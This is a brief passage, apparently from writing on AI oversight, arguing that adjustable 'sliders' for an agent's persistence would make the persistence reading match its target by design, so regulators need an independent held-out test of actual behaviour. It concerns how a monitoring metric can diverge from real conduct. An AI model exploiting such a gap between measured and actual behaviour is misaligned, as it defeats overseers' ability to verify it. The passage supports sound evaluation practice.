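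If the sliders work, an operator could turn down an agent's persistence without retraining it. But the persistence reading would then match the target by design, whether or not the agent's behaviour had changed. A regulator would need to check the behaviour itself, using a test that played no part in the adjustment and scenarios the developer has never seen.
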